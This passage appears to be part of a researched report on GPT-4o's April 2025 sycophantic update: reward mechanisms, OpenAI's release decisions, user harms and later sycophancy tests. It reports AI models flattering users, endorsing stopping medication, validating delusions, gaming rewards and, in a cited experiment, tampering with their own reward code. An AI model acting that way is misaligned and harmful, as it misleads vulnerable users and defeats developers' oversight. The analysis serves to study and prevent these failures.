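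The bias may also depend on who rates the replies. People who hold a misconception tend to prefer the reply that repeats it, and the person who wrote the prompt is especially likely to hold it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the same people write the prompts and rate the replies. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had made a similar point, which Lambert quoted days after the rollback. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the same users who wrote the prompts.

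Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures weakly support this. Chatbot Arena's voters preferred agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims by 23 points, compared with only 3 points in Anthropic's dataset, where crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests themselves. But the datasets also differ in other ways, including the responses people could choose from, so who wrote the requests may not explain the gap.

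The amplification formula applies to any reward, however the developer obtained it, so it covers the thumbs ratings OpenAI added as a signal. The result about *B* doesn't directly cover them, because they aren't comparisons.

### Experiments and a proposed correction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether existing reward models favour agreement, using questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests. In one question, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and tentatively suggests that it can. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

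The reward models gave agreeing responses the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts and correcting responses the higher score on the rest, so human feedback doesn't always push towards sycophancy. Some of the preference for agreement may be a preference for style, because a model told to support the user may also write more confidently or encouragingly, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment.

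The researchers then checked whether these scores predicted behaviour. They had a different model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. After reinforcement learning, this second model was also more sycophantic overall. These results support the proposed mechanism on factual questions, but they don't establish what happened inside OpenAI, because nobody outside the company could test its reward signals.

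The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief:

*r*′(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ*A*(*x*, *y*), where λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(*m*₁ / *m*₀)}.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction keeps the model as close as possible to the result of ordinary training without letting sycophancy rise above its base level. In the invented example, λ is 0.01, equal to the flattering reply's lead. The model still flatters people in 20% of its replies, as it did before this training, because the correction only stops training from adding sycophancy.

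The researchers didn't test the correction, though earlier work had reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) distinguishes surface-level sycophancy, such as inserting "you're right that", from deeper forms. Simple penalties can fix the surface-level kind, but a model might then still agree unduly in subtler ways.

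OpenAI could have used such a penalty in April only if it had already suspected a problem. The general formula might have been more useful, because it applies to any behaviour that someone can score. Before training, a developer could score a sample of the base model's responses for many behaviours and check which behaviours the planned reward favours. This could reveal a problem that nobody suspected, provided the behaviour was among those scored. If training changed the model a great deal, the developer would have to repeat the check on responses from the updated model.

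### Reward misspecification or misgeneralization

By OpenAI's account, the April update was mainly a case of reward misspecification. The company says that user ratings can favour agreeable replies and that a signal restraining sycophancy lost influence, both of which are faults in the reward. The flattery also appeared in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where the ratings came from. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise gives sycophancy as an example of minor specification gaming, where a system exploits a flaw in what its designers specified.

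Misgeneralization, the subject of *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), can occur even when the reward is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known example from a video game, in which an agent earned reward only for collecting a coin. During training, going to the end of the level was a good way to reach the coin, so the agent learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin. In GPT-4o's case, however, the reward itself was probably wrong.

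The classification depends on what counts as the specification. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that anyone can identify a single, privileged "specified goal". OpenAI's written rules prohibited flattering users, but its reward apparently encouraged it, so the model broke the rules while doing well on the reward. That conflict existed before the model had learned anything from the new reward, so misspecification seems the better description.

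The model largely learned what its training rewarded, which limits what the case shows about hidden goals. The April conversations could be explained by a habit of warm agreement or by the single-minded pursuit of approval that Cotra described in 2021, and they aren't evidence for one over the other. Even if the model had learned the wrong goal, that would not imply it was hiding anything. Carlsmith separates a model that has merely learned the wrong goal from a schemer, which plays along with training to gain power later.

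The best reply is that OpenAI chose to reward good ratings, not flattery, and training turned this into a tendency that the company had forbidden. The tendency also went far beyond style. OpenAI reported that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. If users had mostly rewarded friendly encouragement, a model that applauded someone for stopping their medication had generalized well beyond what they rewarded. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* raises the possibility that enough reward for sycophancy creates a "generalized drive", which could be very hard to remove.

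Rewarding a behavior in training can affect how a model acts in other settings. In an experiment that Google DeepMind cites, researchers trained models in settings that allowed minor reward gaming, such as sycophancy, and the models later occasionally tampered with their own code to change their reward. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, which spread beyond the condition in which training had rewarded it.

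The reply is right that a developer can reward a serious fault without choosing it, so the case is good evidence about implicit tendencies. It is weaker evidence of misgeneralization, because an angry user may well give a thumbs-up to a response that validates the anger, in which case the reward favored validating anger too. OpenAI could settle this by scoring validating and candid responses to angry or reckless training messages with the April reward, but its account doesn't include that comparison.

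*Epistemic Traps* (2026) offers another explanation, in which part of the fault lies in how the AI system represents what people want. In its formal model, users reward sycophantic replies more often than honest ones, and the system places honesty and agreement on a single scale of preference, so it can't learn about them separately. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o represented its users this way. If it did, more accurate ratings might not have been enough to fix the sycophancy.

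## Which checks the update passed, who objected and why it was released

Two accounts describe OpenAI's decision to release the flattering model. OpenAI published its own on May 2, 2025, a week after the release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries published the other in the New York Times that November, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. In both accounts, OpenAI's measurements favoured the update and some staff had misgivings, but the accounts differ on how clearly those staff had identified the problem.

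### From the March emails to the rollback

OpenAI already knew that ChatGPT could be too eager to please. Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, told the Financial Times in October 2024 that the team had tried to make a preachy early version more cheerful, but the result was "maybe overly friendly" (The Star, *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why*, 2025). In February 2025, members of the team told The Verge they wanted to get rid of "empty praise" (Crouse, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem*, 2025).

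In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders began receiving puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The senders said it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later told the Times that the emails alerted the company to this "new behaviour".

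On March 27 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that its staff called GG. By April 22, three days before OpenAI finished releasing the next update, Crouse was reporting that GG was too sycophantic. In threads with thousands of upvotes, Reddit users complained that the model was relentlessly cheerful and didn't push back on users' worst ideas.

The next version, known internally as HH, began reaching users on Thursday, April 24, and the rollout finished on Friday. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". The same day someone on X wrote that the model had been feeling "very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised to fix it. The complaint was probably about GG as well, because HH had been out for only a day and the user wrote "lately".

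Over the weekend users posted screenshots of their conversations. In one, a user asked in deliberately terrible spelling what IQ the model would guess from their chats, and ChatGPT answered 130 to 145. On Sunday, April 27, Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A company can do this in minutes because it involves no retraining. The change may also have removed part of the cause, since Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said HH had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. But the flattery was also in the model itself. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), pointed out that a company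 can't simply switch off behaviour that fine-tuning has put into a model's weights.

On Monday the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room, and OpenAI began restoring GG. The rollback took about 24 hours and reached paying users last. OpenAI posted a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

### Offline and safety evaluations

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, then tested those on some of its users. Because only high-scoring versions reached the user test, HH's good offline scores were to be expected by the time of the launch decision.

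OpenAI says that these offline evaluations, "especially those testing behavior", generally looked good. It treated them as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. It hasn't published the scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether any single result had changed in a worrying way. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, so a model that had improved at mathematics but also begun praising every business plan would have looked like an improvement.

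The safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users but included some health questions. That makes HH's reported replies about medication harder to explain. The test prompts may have asked for advice, whereas the user who had stopped taking medication was announcing a decision and wanted approval. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't released the prompts. The company also doesn't say whether HH went through red teaming.

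A test for sycophancy might not have stopped the release of HH even if OpenAI had run one. The company was already developing evaluations of hallucination and deception, but it used them mainly to track progress over time, not to block launches. It could have treated a poor sycophancy score the same way, as something to improve in the next version.

Georgetown Law says the release came as safety work at OpenAI was weakening, and cites a Financial Times report on April 10 that the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. No public evidence connects that cut to HH. The lack of a test for flattery is enough to explain the result, since testers given twice as long to run the same evaluations would still not have measured it.

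### The A/B test

The A/B test mattered most to the decision. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's responses to the other versions' and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI says it launched the model "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

Those signals were not independent of the training. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both as a reward when it trained HH and as a measure of success when it tested HH. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them, whether through better answers or through compliments. Good ratings in the A/B test showed that the training had raised ratings, but not which of the two HH had learned to give.

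The test still had some value because new conversations with real people could have exposed a model that scored well in training but that users disliked. It also included side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which OpenAI doesn't say it trained on. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery raises these measures too, so their agreement with the ratings is little evidence that a model doesn't flatter users.

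Choosing a winner by A/B test also adds selection pressure beyond that of training. If the candidate versions had happened to differ in how much they flattered people, picking the one users liked best would tend to pick a flattering one, even if no reward in training had favoured flattery. Shapira and colleagues saw an equivalent effect with single replies when they kept the highest-scoring of several. In HH's case, OpenAI appears to have first trained on users' approval and then selected for it.

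OpenAI also had some reason to question what a rise in daily use meant. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, a decision that was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day had become an important measure. But in late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though this may be because unhappy people talk to chatbots more.

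Lambert, who thinks the flattery was a mistake, wrote that raising retention "isn't remotely on their radar" for the people who train model behaviour at the leading laboratories. That may be true of the trainers, but the Times shows that retention was one of the main numbers for the people who chose among the finished models. Their preference for models that kept users returning could have helped select a flattering one, even if nobody wanted it to flatter.

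### How much each result should have counted

The weight of a test result depends on how much more often it occurs when the fault is present than when it is absent. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds after the result = odds before × *P*(result | sycophantic) / *P*(result | not sycophantic).

In this invented example, one update in ten is markedly sycophantic, so the odds are 1 to 9. A sycophantic update wins its A/B test 90% of the time, and any other update wins 60% of the time. Winning multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which makes them 1 to 6, so the probability that the update is sycophantic rises from 10% to about 14%.

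Now suppose that experienced testers say a model feels off in 60% of sycophantic cases and 10% of the others. Their objection multiplies the odds by 6. Starting from 1 to 6, the odds are now even, and the developer should think it as likely as not that the update is sycophantic. (This assumes that the two results are unrelated once you know whether the model is sycophantic.)

The real figures are unknown, and the conclusion depends heavily on how often testers raise false alarms. If they had objected to half of all harmless updates, their objection to this one would barely have changed the odds. But the A/B win could be evidence against sycophancy only if flattering models won less often than honest ones, which is implausible. OpenAI weighed the users' approval against the testers' doubts as if both were opinions about the same thing.

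### What the testers noticed

OpenAI said some of its testers "had indicated that the model behavior 'felt' slightly off". It said sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The Times reports a sharper objection. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the final spot check, and one member said that HH felt off. According to the report, the complaint was that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that Model Behavior had created a channel on the company's Slack to discuss sycophancy.

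Both accounts may be accurate. "Explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" could refer to a formal record of test results, which might not have included a Slack conversation. Over-the-top language is also a matter of tone and style, so one group of testers may have described the problem in general terms while another called it sycophancy. The phrase "this problem of sycophancy" is the reporters' own, and they don't quote any of the messages.

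Each account also has weaknesses. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, and its statement that nobody had flagged sycophancy makes that mistake look more forgivable. The employees were speaking months later, after lawsuits and much criticism, and could easily have remembered an early worry as a clear warning. Still, three people remembered a channel set up for a specific purpose, and a detail like that is less likely to come from hindsight than a feeling is. At least some staff had probably identified the problem as sycophancy before release. It is not known how widely they said so, or whether the people who approved the launch had heard it described that way. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised the release and what reports from testers existed, and OpenAI's two posts do not include either answer.

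### Failures to detect, to name and to act

A release process can fail because nobody notices a fault, because people notice it without recognising what it is, or because they recognise it and the company goes ahead anyway. The formal evaluations for the April release could not detect flattery, but according to both accounts, people at OpenAI noticed something before the launch. The release is often described as a failure of detection, but that is true only of the evaluations, not of the company as a whole.

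The testers may have noticed something much milder than what followed. Neither account says that a tester saw HH applaud someone for stopping medication or encourage a delusion. An expert who chats with a model for a few hours, probably about ordinary subjects, would see gushing compliments and might reasonably consider them a problem of tone. So OpenAI detected the flattering style before release but, as far as anyone has reported, not its dangerous form.

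The claim that staff failed to name the fault relies on OpenAI's own account, and the Slack channel is evidence against it. Naming the fault still mattered, because "slightly off" is hard to weigh against good test results and doesn't tell anyone what to test next. If somebody had told the launch meeting that HH praised bad plans, an engineer could have tested for that the same afternoon. There is no report that anyone told the meeting this, even though the Model Spec already had a name for the fault, sycophancy.

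The failure to act is the best documented of the three, because OpenAI admits it. The company says it considered whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", decided to launch, and later concluded that this "was the wrong call". According to the Times, performance metrics outweighed subjective impressions.

There was a case for releasing the update. Lambert estimates that such a release involves hundreds of signals, and nearly all of these looked good. He adds that slightly strange models are common, that it is hard to say what is wrong with them, and that researchers build their careers on trusting what they can measure. OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle and didn't plan to announce it in detail. If a company cancelled every release that seemed odd to someone, it would release very little. To judge whether the launch was a poor decision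 or a reasonable one that turned out badly, you would need the testers' record on earlier updates, including GG, and OpenAI hasn't published it.

Even on a generous reading, OpenAI had options besides launching or cancelling the update. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that when experts say the vibes are off, a developer must at least find out why before it goes ahead. A delay of a few days would have done OpenAI little harm, and a targeted test would have measured the behavior behind the vague objection. This is the most persuasive criticism of the decision because it doesn't depend on hindsight about how bad HH would turn out to be.

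### The reforms OpenAI promised

OpenAI's reforms addressed all three failures to some degree. To detect more problems, it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec. To act on what it found, it would treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" and even when A/B tests looked good. Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. The company also promised to give spot checks more weight, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before general release.

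The April 29 post had been vaguer and focused more on personalisation. In it, OpenAI said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and would let users choose among several default personalities. Neither measure would necessarily reduce sycophancy, because users who like being told that all their ideas are brilliant may stay satisfied for a long time and may choose a personality that flatters them.

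The most important promise was to let concerns about behaviour block a release, since without it a new test would have had no more authority than the testers did. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* welcomed the promise and was astonished that OpenAI hadn't done this before. It also wanted the expert testers to have a veto, so that the rest of the company would have to persuade them, and complained that OpenAI tests only for particular named faults and was now adding one more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, hoped the company would write an evaluation for every goal in the Model Spec, which would cover many more faults but still miss those the document doesn't mention.

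OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, or to keep the measures it trains on separate from those it uses to judge the result. A developer could keep them separate by using one kind of evidence, such as experts' ratings of real conversations, only to judge the model and never to train it. That evidence would be independent of training at first, but would gradually become less so if the developer used it to choose among many versions. Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had arranged no outside verification.

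### Did users catch it?

It is fair to say that users found HH's conspicuous flattery in two days after OpenAI's checks had missed it. Within a weekend they had held hundreds of millions of conversations with the model, compared notes in public and given the company examples that no one could explain away.

The case of GG is much less encouraging. Users had been complaining about it for weeks, and Crouse's article shows that the complaints were public and popular before HH was released. OpenAI left GG in place and went back to it when it withdrew HH, although Altman's post had just described the last couple of updates as sycophantic. According to the Times, GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding that OpenAI didn't want to lose by restoring an older version. OpenAI called the restored version "more balanced", which may well have been true compared with HH. After the rollback,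 eWeek still traced the trouble to the March 27 update.

Users' complaints forced a response when a sudden change made the fault absurd, but not when it was milder. A gradual increase in flattery over several updates might never have set off complaints like those of the weekend of April 26. People also get used to a chatbot's manner, and new users have nothing to compare it with.

User complaints are also the wrong sample, because people who believe the praise have nothing to report. People who ask about a soggy cereal cafe as a joke can tell that the praise is wrong because they already know the right answer is no. The enthusiastic March emails came from people who believed the praise. Connor Leahy, who campaigns on AI risk, noticed something similar when HH came out. Leahy began receiving at least ten times the usual daily number of "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness"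 by email. Leahy called this purely anecdotal, but it suggests that outsiders can notice affected users who never file a complaint.

This also helps to explain how the A/B test and the public reaction could differ so much. An A/B test averages over everyone in it, so a minority who find the model unbearable can be hidden by a majority who mildly like it, while on social media the minority is more visible. The Times wrote that it was OpenAI's "most vocal users" who hated HH, and most people who used it that weekend may well have been pleased with it. A comment quoted by Fortune on April 29, 2025, suggested another reason, that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison but becomes too much when every answer flatters. If so, the length of the test matters, and OpenAI hasn't said how long it lasted.

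Complaints can even mislead a developer. One guided only by their volume would have removed flattery in April 2025 and restored some of it that autumn. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer for people in distress. Some users protested that it was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman was promising them a friendlier ChatGPT, saying the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

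### Learning from release

OpenAI argues that it can't predict every problem and that real use helps it find subtle ones, such as changes in tone. This argument has some merit. No test team is representative of 500 million weekly users across every culture, and the company says it had only recently understood how many of them were asking for deeply personal advice. A chatbot update is also easier to withdraw than most products. OpenAI reversed HH in about a day, and Lambert estimates that the whole episode lasted three and a half days. Other developers and researchers then learned a good deal about how such releases work from OpenAI's public explanation.

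However, this argument assumes that the developer is looking for problems. During this period OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. It could learn about flattery from screenshots people shared, but it had no systematic way to learn about conversations they kept private.

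After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%, equivalent to 1.2 million. The figures show how rare users with these signs are in any test. They describe who uses ChatGPT, so they don't show that it made anyone ill.

An A/B test could have included enough of them. Suppose that a new model raised the share of users with such signs from 0.07% to 0.10%. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, is

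*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares. With *p*₁ = 0.0007 and *p*₂ = 0.0010, *n* is about 148,000. A thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 500,000 people. OpenAI was therefore large enough to look for a rare harm before general release, provided that it had a reliable way to recognise the signs and had decided to count them. A few testers could never have found such a difference, however good their judgement.

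The main objection to learning from release is that people may be harmed before anyone learns anything. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. An accountant in New York came to believe he was living in a simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto believed he had invented a formula that would break the internet. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because reporters collected them without a comparison group and some of the people might have become ill anyway.

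They also can't be blamed on HH, which was the default model for only a few days. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking with ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and finally gave him instructions for tying a noose. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The conversations began weeks before HH was released, so HH can't explain them. Sycophancy also isn't the only fault at issue, since OpenAI acknowledged in response to the suit that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

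Many more suits have followed, and by December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* says the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. One complaint concerns Bowen Wan, who reduced her epilepsy medication from 400 milligrams a day to nothing, allegedly with ChatGPT's help. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) notes that many of their accusations resemble earlier ones against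 Meta, so these suits cover much more than one model's sycophancy.

None of this establishes that sycophancy caused a particular death. If it did contribute to some of these crises, GG probably matters more than HH, because far more conversations took place with GG, both before the April update and after the rollback. That weakens the argument from reversibility. OpenAI could undo HH within a day because everyone could see what was wrong with it. GG's problems were less obvious, so it stayed in service, and the people it affected most were among the least likely to object.

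The proposed alpha phase would help in one respect, because volunteers would know they were trying something unfinished. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* objects that an alpha release is effectively a release and needs the same precautions. Volunteers are also likely to be enthusiasts who know the product well and would be good at noticing that a new version had started flattering everyone. But users who had begun to believe the flattery might not volunteer, or might volunteer and praise the new version.

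## Tests for sycophancy since May 2025 and what they miss

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Three and a half months earlier, it had released HH, the GPT-4o update it later rolled back, without testing it for sycophancy.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports measurements of sycophancy from an offline evaluation and from live use. The offline evaluation used messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could elicit a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. The fast model that answers most questions in ChatGPT, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI checked a random sample of gpt-5-main's replies to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paid users.

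OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% in the offline evaluation. The exact scores give a 64% reduction, close to the reductions in live use.

Neither document gives a score for HH, the withdrawn version. The baseline for these figures was the most recent GPT-4o, more than three months after the rollback. OpenAI chose the test messages to elicit sycophancy, so the 14.5% figure doesn't show how often GPT-4o flattered people in ordinary use. The live measurement avoids that problem, but OpenAI gave only the relative change. A 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

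To get these results, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on examples that would normally lead a model to agree too much and taught it not to. It also had a grader score replies for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI doesn't say in the system card whether the same grader also marked the tests. If it did, some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 learning what that grader counts as sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, calls the reduction a large improvement but raises the concern that penalising obvious flattery will eventually produce flattery that users don't notice.

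Many users immediately complained that GPT-5 was cold, which is some evidence that its manner had changed and doesn't depend on OpenAI's grader. These complaints can't rule out subtler flattery, though.

### How many prompts a test needs

If a model gives a sycophantic reply to a share *p* of test prompts, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.145 and *n* = 20, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.855²⁰, or about 96%. One person could write twenty such prompts in an afternoon. At gpt-5-main's rate of 5.2%, the chance with twenty prompts is only 66%, and a tester would need 57 prompts to reach 95%.

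A single sycophantic reply wouldn't have been a reason to withhold HH, because the GPT-4o versions on either side of it presumably gave some too. OpenAI would have needed to compare HH's rate with its predecessor's. The formula used earlier for A/B tests, with the same settings, gives the number of prompts for each model. Detecting a rise from 14.5% to 29% takes about 123 prompts, and detecting a rise from 14.5% to 17% takes about 3,300. (Both figures assume a reliable grader.)

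Even 3,300 prompts are few for a company that can generate and grade replies automatically, so sample size would not have stopped OpenAI from measuring how often the model flattered people in April 2025. But the need for that many prompts suggests how flattery could build up over several updates, since a small test would usually miss each increase.

### Long conversations and delusional beliefs

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. The results, published in August, show that what a developer finds depends heavily on what it chooses to test.

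OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas: conflicting instructions, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), hallucination and scheming. Sycophancy wasn't among them, although OpenAI wrote in the same post that reducing it was already a major effort.

Anthropic tested for sycophancy. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic used investigator agents built on Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations, many of them long and strange. It also ran 50 open-ended audits per model, of about 100 turns each. Every model showed some sycophancy. In the most worrying cases, models validated the delusions of simulated users, some of whom were paranoid. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often, typically after pushing back at first. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic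 Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* likewise reports that the problem grew over longer conversations.

A test that grades only the first reply would miss this pattern, because the first reply may be the most sensible one. GPT-4o has the worst public reputation for flattery but wasn't one of the two worst models here, which suggests that overpraising business plans and giving in to a delusion are partly separate faults.

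The second fault is closer to the crises described in news reports. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), a study of how conversation history affects replies to delusional beliefs, says that the emerging clinical cases mostly involve delusions, often grandiose, without the hallucinations typical of psychotic disorders. Common themes are messianic revelation, belief that the AI is sentient, and intense romantic attachment to it. The chatbot often becomes part of the delusion, so a tester would probably have to simulate a relationship with the chatbot, which a single prompt can't do.

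Anthropic's results show that these models, including one of its own, could behave this way, but not how often any of this happens. The scenarios were artificial, both companies had switched off some safeguards, and Claude models did much of the scoring, which could have introduced bias.

### Taking the user's side

Social sycophancy is excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions and self-image. Besides the Reddit posts discussed earlier, Cheng and colleagues used two other sets of messages to measure it in 11 models. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 48% more often than people did. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

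In *ELEPHANT* (2025), an earlier benchmark from the same group, eight models cleared an average of 42% of the Reddit posters whom the forum had condemned, compared with 51% in the later study. Rates for individual models ranged from 18% to 65%, so the average depends heavily on which models are tested.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how such replies affect people. In two experiments, 1,605 participants each imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set the sycophantic chatbot to endorse users about as often as leading commercial models do.

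| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying the supposed source | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

The researchers compared sycophantic replies with candid ones and had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as support. The results therefore show the difference between affirmation and disapproval, and part of it may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. The live chat was the most realistic experiment and had the smallest effects, but those effects came from a single conversation. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received candid replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received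 sycophantic ones.

The effect on people's judgement did not differ significantly between warm, human-sounding replies and neutral, machine-like ones that took the same side. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI didn't protect them either. A model could therefore become less effusive and still tell people they were right to ignore their sister's calls. This matters for interpreting GPT-5, which OpenAI described as "less effusively agreeable" and as using fewer emojis than GPT-4o.

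### The app and the model behind it

Researchers usually test models through an API, the interface developers use to build their own software. The public mostly uses apps, which may add instructions, safety filters, memory and a system that chooses which model answers. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compared these two kinds of access. It cites a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied primarily on APIs.

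They tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for four behaviours. For three of these, they used 1,000 Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted replies that validated the user, softened criticism or accepted the user's framing of events, with GPT-4o as the grader.

The test for the remaining behaviour, moral sycophancy, needs no grader. The researchers presented 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each side, and asked only for a verdict. In one version of a conflict, a 15-year-old is angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. A model that finds the person asking not at fault both times has contradicted itself, whatever the right answer is.

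| Model | Sycophancy through the API | Sycophancy in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These are averages over the four behaviours, and some of the individual differences are large. The Claude app softened criticism 31 percentage points more often than the API did, and the ChatGPT app accepted the user's framing 30 points more often. DeepSeek cleared both sides of a conflict in 82.3% of cases through the API but only 43.0% in the app. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which feature of the apps caused the differences. They suspect instructions that make the apps warmer, and cite research in which training models to be warm made them more sycophantic.

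Softening criticism and validating feelings are often just polite, so the high totals don't mean that ChatGPT gives bad advice four times out of five. The gap between the app and the API is more informative because both received the same posts. For most of these products, a developer who tests only the bare model would see less sycophancy than customers do. OpenAI's live measurement of GPT-5 was better in this respect because it used replies from ChatGPT itself.

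An earlier study that Klem and Peters describe compared open praise from GPT-4o and GPT-5 in simulated 20-turn conversations. In ChatGPT, the average intensity of praise was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it had cut flattery by more than half. Yet in the later test, ChatGPT-5.3 had the highest total score for social sycophancy of the four apps. That test didn't include GPT-4o, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's models improved on social sycophancy. They do show that low scores for praise don't rule out other kinds of sycophancy.

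### Sycophancy in real requests for advice

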